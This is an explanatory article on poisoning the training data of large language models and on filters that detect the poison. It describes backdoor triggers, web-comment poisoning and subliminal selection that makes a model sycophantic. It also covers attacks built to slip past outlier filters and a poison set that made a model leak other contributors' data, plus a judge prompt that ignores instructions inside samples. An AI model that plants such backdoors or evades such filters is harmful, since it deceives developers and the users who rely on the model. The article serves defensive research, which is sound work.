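# Detecting and filtering poisoned LLM training data after a model has regenerated or rewritten it

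## Poisoned training data and how model-written text enters a training set

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker plants or alters training samples, called poison, so that a model trained on them acquires a behaviour the attacker wants. A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples, so anyone who can add text to that collection has some influence over what the model later writes. Developers try to remove poison before training, usually with automatic filters, because the collection is too large for people to read in full.

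Poisoned text is easier to filter when it is still in the attacker's own words. But language models now write, rephrase and select much of the text that other language models are trained on, so a model can reword the poison before it reaches the filter.

### Payloads, backdoors and traits

If an attacker plants a web comment claiming that Citroen makes more comfortable cars than Renault, the comment is a poison sample. Its payload, the specific content the attacker wants the model to reproduce, is the opinion that Citroen beats Renault.

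A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a model might write in English until a certain string appears in its input, then switch to German. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the testers do not know which trigger to try.

A trait is a general disposition of a model that is not tied to one phrase. Fondness for an animal is a harmless example, which Anthropic has measured by asking models to name their favourite animal. A defender can search the data for a suspected payload, but a trait is harder to search for because text can pass on a fondness for owls without mentioning them.

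### What an attacker can reach at each stage

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from the public web. An attacker doesn't need contact with the developer to poison this data, since publishing a page, editing a wiki or leaving a comment may be enough. The attacker controls the wording but little else, because the crawler's operator decides which pages to collect and the developer decides which to keep.

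Instruction tuning comes next and turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on pairs of prompts and replies. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) notes that this dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining data but has a very large effect on behaviour, and that language models now commonly generate the replies that people used to write. To poison the dataset, an attacker needs some access to the data supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, name outside contractors as one possible route, but add that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have for poisoning the web. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that changes only the instruction,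 so a reviewer who checked only the responses would find nothing wrong.

In preference tuning, a model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those preferred. An attacker with access to the data could alter an answer or just swap the label.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) treats these later stages, together called post-training, as usually private and out of reach for an ordinary web user. That is broadly right, but some public preference datasets draw on open sites such as Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer forum where anyone can post. Also, when a model writes the replies in a private dataset, the dataset inherits whatever that model picked up from its own pretraining.

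### The 250-document study

Researchers used to state the amount of poison an attack needs as a share of the training set, often 0.1%. For a large model, that share would be an impractical amount of text to poison, so models would become safer as they grow. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using a standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained versions of the two smaller models with half and with double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

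The team used a crude backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably produce the backdoor in any model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

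Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted the switch from English to German. Here they reported an attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour. This rate depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on, even though the poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference.

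The figure of 250 comes from this set-up, however. The language switch faded slowly when the team continued training on clean data, and they did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The result matters somewhat less because, as Anthropic notes, attackers were always limited mainly by the difficulty of getting a chosen page into the training data, since anyone sure of getting one page in could simply make it longer.

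Hu and colleagues have since tested a more complicated behaviour, in which a command-line agent issues the attacker's chosen command. They planted it in pretraining, then put the models through clean instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training data (around 500,000 documents), the backdoor still worked in their 4-billion-parameter model on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the rate fell to 1.4% in a single run. A prompt counts as a success if any one of 32 attempts produces the command, so these rates overstate how reliably the backdoor works. A backdoor of this kind can outlast clean post-training, but 250 documents would probably not be enough to make it dependable.

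### How much planted web text survives collection

Souly and colleagues put their poison directly into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how much poison would reach a training set if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. They worked with archived pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and posted nothing on live sites. They replaced real comments on these pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the open tools behind Dolma 3, a public pretraining dataset. Each share below is a share of what passed the previous step.

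| Step | Condition for survival | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Page | The page carries user comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction | The comment remains after software strips the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | The page passes blocklists and checks on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Language filter | The page counts as English | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | The page scores above the threshold for its topic | 47.1% |

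The last three steps together let through 5.5% of pages with planted comments, so about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries would pass every step (3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%). An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final set. The filters score whole pages, so whether a planted comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their natural comments passed the same filters 7.2% of the time, not far from the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Advertisements are another way to get text onto other people's pages, but the researchers examined more than a million advertising slots and found no text advertisement that a crawler of this type would have captured.

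Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% estimate with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but the comparison holds only for an attacker who tries every page in the crawl. They also counted comment platforms and found that only about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts without an account. Counting those pages alone would lower the estimate to around 0.03%. The test covered only one pipeline, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

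To measure the effect on models, the same team pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing a small amount of poison. The poison favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. The team measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% with poison at 0.001% of tokens, and 71.5% at 0.1%.

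Clean instruction tuning then removed most of the slant. At the 0.1% rate, the largest model ended 2.6 percentage points above its unpoisoned counterpart and the smallest ended 7.4 points above. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels and read like ordinary prose, the largest model kept no slant. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, survived better in larger models, so neither trend should be assumed to hold for all poisoning.

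### Three routes through a model

In all of these experiments, the poison entered training in its author's original words, but models now write or rewrite much training text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of model-generated text for Arcee AI's Trinity models, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages, and an instruction-tuning set that includes material from stronger models. Poison can pass through a model in three ways before it reaches the training set, and the Citroen comments would look different to a filter after each.

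The first is regeneration, in which a model that has learned from poison writes new samples for another model's training set. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workflow. One developer trains a model on a corpus that happens to contain poison. A second developer collects clean questions from public datasets, real users or paid writers, has the first model answer them, and trains a new model on the answers. This practice is called distillation, and the first model is the teacher and the new one the student. Distillation can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for each token instead of its finished text.

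The second developer's filter would receive none of the planted comments, only answers about algebra and baking and perhaps a few fluent recommendations of Citroen in reply to questions about which car to buy. The attacker has no control over the questions. Liang and colleagues define the infection rate as the share of generated samples that contain the payload, so three such recommendations in a thousand answers would be an infection rate of 0.3%. In practice, the rate depends on the kind of poison.

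The second way is rewriting, in which a model rephrases existing samples one at a time and keeps their meaning, for instance by turning a web page into questions and answers. A clumsy comment about Citroen becomes a smooth sentence that makes the same claim. The filter still has roughly one poisoned output for each poisoned input, but rewriting may have removed any odd spelling or repeated phrase that linked the comments. In a test by Graf and colleagues with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, planted opinions survived rephrasing in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. A developer who rewrites text in-house can filter the originals first, but one who buys rewritten text or trains on a teacher model's answers never has the text that the attacker wrote.

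In the third case, the model only selects text. Developers already use models this way. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, lists model-based quality filtering among its steps. If a model biased towards Citroen scored genuine car reviews, it might keep more of those that favour the brand. Each review would be authentic and unaltered, and possibly older than the attack, so a filter that examined reviews one at a time would have no grounds for removing them. The bias would be in the proportion of favourable reviews, and a defender would also need the discarded reviews to detect it.

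Data selection can also change a model's behavior through text with no visible connection to that change. Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced one such method in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026). It scores existing preference pairs by how far a model's choice between the two answers shifts when the model has a given trait, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the method to fondness for owls, using pairs from Stack Exchange and similar collections. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selects 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in a public dataset to promote sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. Preference tuning on those pairs left the model more sycophantic than tuning on a random selection did. A filter that searches for flattery or owls could miss such pairs, because the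 individual pairs need not contain either.

### Measuring a filter

Two rates describe how well a filter separates poison from clean text. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned samples it removes. The false-positive rate is the share of clean samples it removes.

Because poison is so rare, a filter can have good true-positive and false-positive rates and still give a poor result. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a filter with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% removes 225 of them and leaves 25, well below the 100 that failed to plant a reliable backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. But it also discards about a million clean documents. Only about one in 4,400 discarded documents is poisoned, so nobody could confirm the filter's findings by reading what it removed. If the attacker plants 2,500 documents instead, the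 same filter leaves 250, which was enough to plant a backdoor at every model size in those experiments. This is why Hu and colleagues argue that filters against pretraining poison need near-perfect recall.

The attack success rate after filtering is the more direct measure, but it needs a baseline, because the unpoisoned model in the Citroen experiments already favoured the attacker's choice slightly more than half the time. The success rate can also be used where true and false positive rates are hard to define, since those rates require every sample to be either poisoned or clean. Planted comments fit that requirement, and their rewritten versions mostly do too. Selected preference pairs can be labelled only by convention, because the same pair is harmless in the full dataset and part of an attack in the chosen subset.

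## Filters that look for statistically unusual samples

Many filters score each sample by how far it departs from normal data, then discard the most extreme. These outlier methods are attractive against unknown backdoors because the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants. But the poison usually has to be a small minority of the data, since otherwise it affects what counts as normal. It also has to differ from clean text in what the filter measures.

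Most outlier methods come from research on classifiers, which assign each input one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In these studies, the attacker usually adds a trigger to some inputs and gives them a false label. Several of the methods depend on such labels, which a language model's training text does not have.

### Word counts

A comment that praises Citroen will usually contain the word "Citroen", so a defender can start by counting words. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) flag samples using the ratio of a word's count in the suspect dataset to its count in a reference dataset. They count a word missing from the reference as appearing once, to avoid dividing by zero. They set the threshold so that the filter would wrongly remove 5% of Dolly, a public instruction dataset.

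This filter assumes that poisoned samples contain certain words unusually often and that the defender has trustworthy reference data on similar subjects. The subjects need to match because a collection of French car reviews would have a high ratio for "Citroen" even if no one had poisoned it.

Where samples have labels, the defender can do without the reference. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, test whether a word occurs with one label more often than chance would explain:

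z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / n)

In this formula, p is the share of all samples with that label, p̂ is the share among samples containing the word, and n is the number of those samples. Suppose half of all reviews are negative and a word appears in 400 reviews, 390 of them negative. Then p̂ is 0.975 and z is 19, far higher than an ordinary word would reach by chance. The filter discards every sample that contains a word with an extreme score.

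He et al. tested this on four classification datasets with three kinds of trigger, poisoning 20% of the training data. The filter caught at least 98.8% of the poisoned samples in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the other, where the trigger was a sentence structure, it missed 25.9% of them. When the trigger was a whole sentence inserted into film reviews, the filter caught all the poisoned reviews but also removed 24.6% of the clean ones. The method works because the attacker has tied a word to a label, and web pages have no labels.

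### Perplexity and training loss

Random strings and misplaced words are hard to predict, so a language model gives them a low probability. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one score for a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

A sentence of four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 has a perplexity of about 2.8, the same as if the model had 2.8 equally likely choices at each step. Adding a nonsense token with a probability of 1/10,000 raises this to 14.5, if the other probabilities stay the same. Adding that token to a 100-token text with the same starting perplexity raises it only to 3.1. A filter that scores whole documents can therefore miss a short trigger on a long page.

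ONION, a method described in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), deletes each token in turn, recalculates the perplexity, and flags the sample as suspicious if the change is large. It assumes that the trigger is a word that doesn't fit its context.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own filter with ONION. When the trigger was rare words, ONION cut the attack success rate from 84.6% to 5.9% on one question-answering dataset, but only from 99.5% to 91.1% on another. When the trigger was Bible-style prose, which has no single odd word to delete, the attack still succeeded at least 92% of the time on all four datasets. ONION also deleted useful words, which lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 25 percentage points.

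Poisoned text can even be more predictable than clean text. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied BenchDoor attacks, in which the poisoned data also raises a model's score on a public benchmark, giving developers a reason to use it. Their triggers included a way of formatting multiple-choice options and the topic of the text, neither of which requires an unusual word. The attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of test prompts, with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned.

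The team scored the inputs with GPT-2, a small, old language model, and allowed a false-positive rate of up to 5%. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a random poisoned sample has a higher perplexity than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 24.7 | 20.7 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
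| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject (harmless but sensitive requests) | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0.084 | 0% |

On MMLU, discarding a random 5% of the data would have removed about 5% of the poison, which is more than the filter removed.

Training loss, a related score, measures how badly a model predicts the desired output after some training. A loss filter discards the samples with the highest loss, on the assumption that poison conflicts with the rest of the data and is hard to learn. But a backdoor can be very easy to learn, because the same cue always leads to the same kind of output. When Wu and colleagues ranked samples by loss after two rounds of training, the AUROC was 0.029 for MMLU and 0.000 for the other two tasks, which means that nearly every poisoned sample had a lower loss than nearly every clean one.

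Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help, and on these datasets removing samples with unusually low loss would have worked very well. But a defender doesn't know in advance which end of the scale to cut. Gibberish has high perplexity and BenchDoor poison has low perplexity, so a filter against both would have to divide its allowed false positives between the two ends. Clean samples with short, obvious answers would also have low loss. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once and compared equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples, so it is unclear how well the reversed filter would work when poison is rare.

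### Activation clustering

Other methods examine the lists of numbers, called representations or activations, that each layer of a neural network produces as it processes an input. Inputs that the network treats alike have representations that are close together, so a defender can look for samples whose representations are far from the others.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a classifier on the untrusted data. They run every training sample through it and record the activations of its last hidden layer. Then they group the samples by label, reduce the activations to a few dimensions, and split each label's samples into two clusters. The classifier may give a clean stop sign and one with a backdoor trigger the same label for different reasons, and this difference should show in the activations.

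The procedure always produces two clusters, even when there is no poison, so the defender must decide whether either is suspicious. The simplest check compares their sizes. Chen and colleagues found that a clean class tended to split roughly in half, while a poisoned class split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. A second check measures how clearly the clusters separate. For a third, the defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and tests whether it gives the removed samples a different label. The first two checks assume that poison makes up less than half of the class. The size check also assumes that clean data has no small natural subgroup, such as reviews written in verse.

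### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

A related method looks for the single direction in which the representations vary most. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, do this in five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record a representation R(x) for each sample x.
2. For each label, calculate the average representation R̂ and subtract it from every sample.
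3. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction along which the centred representations vary most.
4. Give each sample the score ((R(x) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the largest amount of poison the defender expects, and train again.

This works because a separate group of samples adds variance. If a share ε of the samples is poisoned and the poisoned average lies a distance Δ from the clean one, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. When this term is large enough, the top singular vector points roughly towards the poison.

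Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The condition requires a Δ of about 11σ when 5% of the samples are poisoned, and about 155σ when 250 in a million are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, so the method can work with smaller gaps. But the gap it needs still grows as poison becomes rarer. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, reports attacks that succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned, a rate at which the condition requires a gap of about 24σ.

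On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the filter often removed all the poisoned images. After retraining, the model's error rate on images with the trigger was within 1% of a clean model's. The filter did not work on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues explain that the trigger is such a strong clue to the label that the network amplifies it, which separates the poisoned images from the clean ones.

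That separation doesn't always appear. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images whose representations lay close to those of the target class. In a test on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, the spectral filter was given the class to search and could flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images in most cases and about half of them in the best case.

He et al. compared both methods with their own word–label scores on text. The table below shows the results for a trigger made of rare words. Each cell gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate, in per cent.

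| Dataset | Word–label scores | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 100 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 14.4 | 33.8 / 33.4 |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 100 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 39.2 | 31.1 / 32.8 |
| AG News (news topics) | 100 / 3.6 | 0.6 / 36.3 | 49.4 / 50.1 |
| QNLI (questions and sentences) | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 3.6 | 38.0 / 38.0 |

The spectral filter removed clean and poisoned samples at almost the same rate, so it did no better than chance. Clustering either worked well or failed completely. On OLID and AG News, it removed more than a third of the clean samples and almost none of the poison, as would happen if it kept the poisoned cluster and discarded a clean one. Because 20% of all the data was poisoned and placed under a single label, the poison may not have been a small minority of that class.

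Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) explain in *SPECTRE* one way the spectral method fails. Clean data varies more in some directions than in others. For example, clean reviews might have a standard deviation of 10 along a direction related to length and 1 along the direction that separates the poison. If the poisoned reviews sit 6 units away along the second direction, the top singular vector will still follow length, and the poisoned reviews will look ordinary.

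SPECTRE corrects this by rescaling the representations. It first reduces them to fewer dimensions, then estimates the average and covariance of the clean data with statistical methods that a small amount of poison cannot distort much. Finally, it rescales every direction so that clean data varies equally in all of them, a step called whitening. In the example, reviews have a standard deviation of 1 in both directions after whitening, and the poison stands out at 6.

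To score the rescaled samples, SPECTRE gives more weight to directions with more remaining variance, but doesn't rely on the top direction alone. If h is a rescaled representation and Σ is the covariance of all of them, the score is:

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Setting α to 0 treats all directions equally, and a very large α counts only the top one. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In a test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while α = 4 left none.

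SPECTRE's improvement over the original spectral filter matters most when few images are poisoned. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per label, and 125 poisoned images were enough to create a backdoor that worked 63% of the time. The original filter failed with between 64 and 256 poisoned images. It removed clean images instead, which made the backdoor stronger. SPECTRE removed the backdoor across the whole range.

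However, SPECTRE requires the defender to supply the poison rate, and its mathematical guarantee assumes that clean representations follow a multidimensional Gaussian distribution. The number of samples needed for the guarantee grows with 1/ε², where ε is the poison rate, so halving the rate quadruples the number needed. Hayase and colleagues found that choosing a moderate number of dimensions, 60, could make the method fail completely.

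### Outliers in text without labels

To find hidden traits in instruction data, Draganov and colleagues adapted these methods by replacing the classifier with a ready-made sentence encoder, a model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning. They encoded each prompt together with its answer and searched the results for outliers. The defender doesn't have to train a model on suspect data, but loses the amplification that Tran and colleagues relied on. Because the encoder has never learned the backdoor, it will separate the poison only if the text has an unusual meaning or style.

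They also used an isolation forest, which needs no labels. It randomly picks one of the numbers in the representation and a cut-off, splits the samples there, and repeats this on each resulting group until every sample is alone. A sample far from the others tends to end up alone after only a few cuts, so the filter averages the number of cuts over many random runs and flags the samples with the lowest averages. The method relies on poisoned samples being few and scattered. A dense group of them takes many cuts to break up, so its members can look as normal as clean samples.

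### Gradient spectral entropy

GradSentry, Zhao and colleagues' filter for fine-tuning data, mostly avoids comparing samples with one another. For each sample, it calculates a gradient for only the model's output layer, which describes how training on that sample would change that layer's weights. The output layer turns the model's internal representation into a score for each possible next token.

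This gradient is a large table of numbers. GradSentry keeps one eighth of the rows and one eighth of the columns, then calculates the 16 largest singular values, which measure how much of the change lies in each of 16 independent directions. It divides each value by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and calculates the entropy:

H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

H is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole change, 0.25 if two directions account for half each, and 1 if all 16 have equal shares. Zhao and colleagues expect clean samples to reinforce a few directions that the model already uses. A poisoned sample must preserve normal behaviour and also link the trigger to a new output, which should spread the change across more directions and raise H. The filter plots the scores for the whole dataset, looks for a low-entropy peak and a high-entropy peak, and removes samples that score above the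 valley between them. If it can't find two peaks, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

The team tested GradSentry with Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 samples. With 10% of the samples poisoned, it caught every poisoned sample for all four trigger types on all four datasets, and the attack success rate fell to zero. It also caught every poisoned sample at poison rates from 1% to 90%. Two competing filters that rely on clustering did much worse when most of the samples were poisoned, so GradSentry does not seem to depend on poisoned samples being a minority.

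When the data contained no poison, the filter kept 97.17% of the samples on average, with more than 99% kept on three datasets and 89.36% on the fourth, WebQA. When WebQA was poisoned, a little under half of the samples it removed were clean.

The perfect detection rate was for poison that is easy to detect, though. In all 16 combinations, the attacker's output was the same invitation to click on a malicious link, added to the end of an answer. Zhao and colleagues say that this ending dominates the gradient. The signal was strongest at the output layer, while most of the earlier layers they tried gave many false alarms. GradSentry may therefore be detecting the out-of-place link more than the trigger. A fluent recommendation of Citroen in reply to a question about cars might not produce a similar gradient, and the experiments did not include anything like it.

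Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows how the filter works and surrounds the malicious output with more ordinary material. The filter still caught all the poison. They did not test poison optimised directly for a low entropy score, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

### The cost of searching for rare poison

When poison is rare, most of what a filter discards is clean. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the poison at the 5% false-positive rate that Wu and colleagues allowed. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, it removes 225 poisoned documents and about 50,000 clean ones, so only one in every 223 documents removed is poisoned. If 100,000 are poisoned, the same filter removes 90,000 poisoned documents and 45,000 clean ones, so two thirds of what it removes is poison.

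Much of the evidence for outlier methods comes from conditions like those in the second case. He et al. poisoned 20% of their data and Zhao et al. usually poisoned 10%, while Souly et al. needed to poison well under 0.01% to plant backdoors in pretraining. Even if GradSentry kept its perfect detection rate and its average loss of 2.83% of clean samples, it would remove about 28,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. The filter in the first example would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02% for half of the documents it removed to be poisoned.

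Losing 5% of a web corpus may be acceptable, since ordinary quality filters discard much more, but an outlier filter removes unusual text disproportionately. In Wu and colleagues' test, the median perplexity was 233 for clean tweets and 25 for clean exam questions, so a single threshold for a mixed dataset would remove a lot of informal writing and very little exam text. A developer could use an outlier filter as a first pass and run a slower check only on the documents it flags, which would be 50,000 out of a million at a 5% flag rate. This would reduce false positives but would not catch poison that the first pass missed.

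### Attackers who anticipate the filter

In many tests of outlier filters, the attacker made no effort to avoid them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, examined what happens when the attacker does. They used five filters, each of which discards samples that are far from normal by a different measure:

- distance from the average of the sample's class
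- distance from that average along the line joining the averages of the two classes
- training loss
- distance from the main directions in which the data varies
- distance from the sample's fifth-nearest neighbour

The attacker wanted to make the classifier less accurate rather than plant a backdoor, and could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender removed the most unusual 5% of each class. None of the existing attacks tested got past these filters, but the new ones did. They raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

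This result arises partly because small groups of poisoned samples can evade filters based on neighbours, loss and directions of variation. If several poisoned samples lie close together, each has near neighbours and passes the neighbour test. The model also tends to fit the group more closely, which lowers its loss, and the group can shift the main directions of variation towards itself. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common types of linear classifier and a fixed filter, grouping the poison in this way does not make the attack less effective.

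Filters based on class averages are harder to influence, because 3% of the data barely moves an average. That stability also makes their thresholds predictable, so an attacker can search for the most damaging samples within the permitted distance. The filter will accept these samples because it checks only distance.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and the classifiers were simple linear models, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. The reasoning applies better to them, since any fixed measure of strangeness leaves room for harmful samples that score as normal. Several reworded copies of one false claim would also tend to form a close group, even if the model that reworded them was only cleaning up the text.

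### Datasets written by a fluent model

A fluent model can remove the differences that outlier filters measure, even without an attacker's help. Its sentences are easy to predict, so clean and poisoned samples both have low perplexity. When Souly and colleagues planted their switch to German in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through fine-tuning, they had the same model write the German answers so that the poison would stay close to its normal output.

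Detectors built for text also struggle with natural-looking poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned samples among 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The poisoned samples were ordinary, relevant pairs of instructions and answers. Most configurations of three anomaly detectors found none of them, and the best configuration missed more than half.

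The assumption that poisoned samples are a minority can also fail. In the main datasets that Draganov and colleagues built, a teacher with a hidden preference wrote every answer, so there was no clean majority to compare against. Comparing word counts with human writing would mostly detect the teacher's general writing habits. It would be better to compare them with answers to the same prompts from the same teacher without the preference. Draganov and colleagues gave one version of their word-count filter such answers, but a real defender would rarely have them.

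If one fluent model has supplied the vocabulary, grammar and tone of every sample, a filter could still examine what each sample claims or estimate how training on it would change a model.

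## Filters that judge content or trace influence

A developer can have another large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, read each sample and decide whether to keep it. The judge responds to a sample's meaning rather than how unusual it is, so rewording a false claim should not hide it. However, it can only catch poison that looks wrong when read alone. Training-data attribution starts from something a trained model has done and estimates which training samples were responsible, so it can only begin once someone has noticed the bad behaviour.

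### LLM judges

A defender who has no particular attack in mind can have the judge list what to look for. Draganov and colleagues tested a two-stage filter that works this way. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini first read 1,000 samples and listed suspicious themes. It then compared every sample in the dataset with the list, and the filter removed those that matched. On a standard backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, the filter removed all the poisoned samples and 6% of the clean ones. On datasets with hidden traits, it removed between 0.1% and 1.2% of the samples.

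The first stage can easily miss rare poison. If a million documents include 250 poisoned ones, a random subset of 1,000 has a 78% chance of containing none. Even if the subset contains some poison, the judge may not spot a theme, since three recommendations of Citroen would look normal among a thousand answers on many subjects. If the judge did list praise for Citroen as a theme, the second stage would also discard honest reviews that favour the brand.

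The second stage takes the most compute because the judge has to process the whole dataset. This is practical for tens of thousands of instruction samples, but less so for trillions of tokens of pretraining data. Training involves a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as much compute. Reading the data needs only the forward pass, so a judge as large as the model being trained would add about a third to the training compute, not counting the compute needed to write its verdicts. A judge one tenth the size would add about 3%, but would probably miss more of the subtle poison.

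Some poisoned samples contain almost nothing that a judge could recognise as malicious. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attack meant to make a model reveal maths questions that other people had contributed to its training data. The dataset contained 100 poisoned samples and 5,040 benign ones. Each poisoned sample was a request for a question on some topic, followed by an ordinary question. The judge checked whether each sample suited a dataset for solving maths and coding problems, whether the reply addressed the request, and whether anything in it was unsafe, private or an attempt to get round safeguards. The judge's prompt also included an instruction to ignore any instructions inside a sample, since an attacker could write one that asks for approval.

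The judge caught 4.1% of the poison, and only 1.7% of the samples it flagged were poison. By those figures, it also flagged about 230, or 4.6%, of the benign samples, so random selection would have done as well. The best anomaly detector that the researchers ran on the same data examined only the responses. It found 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the samples it flagged were poison.

Nothing in these samples is harmful by itself, but training on them made Qwen2.5-14B reproduce more of the other contributors' questions almost word for word (8.4%, compared with 2.4% without the poison). The one visible sign for the judge was that the poisoned samples asked for problems instead of solving them. A prompt that banned such requests might have worked, but the developer would have had to anticipate the attack.

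In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on a related problem, in which fine-tuning on harmless-looking data weakens a model's safety training. They had Qwen 3 8B rate the safety of all 939,343 samples in Tulu 3, a public dataset, on a scale from 0 to 5, and discarded the worst 20%. They then fine-tuned small models on the rest and measured how often an automated attack made them comply with harmful requests. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the rate was 47.7% with the full dataset and 47.3% after filtering. For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 38% to 39%.

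The 20% quota probably made the judge look worse than it was. The filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the samples from several unrelated subsets, including maths problems and questions about tables. It broke ties at random, so these near-identical rates suggest that the judge gave most samples a score of 0 and the filter filled the rest of the quota at random. If so, the judge flagged only about 5% of the data. When the team removed 10% of the data instead, the attack rate for the Llama model fell to 35%.

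### How influence functions work

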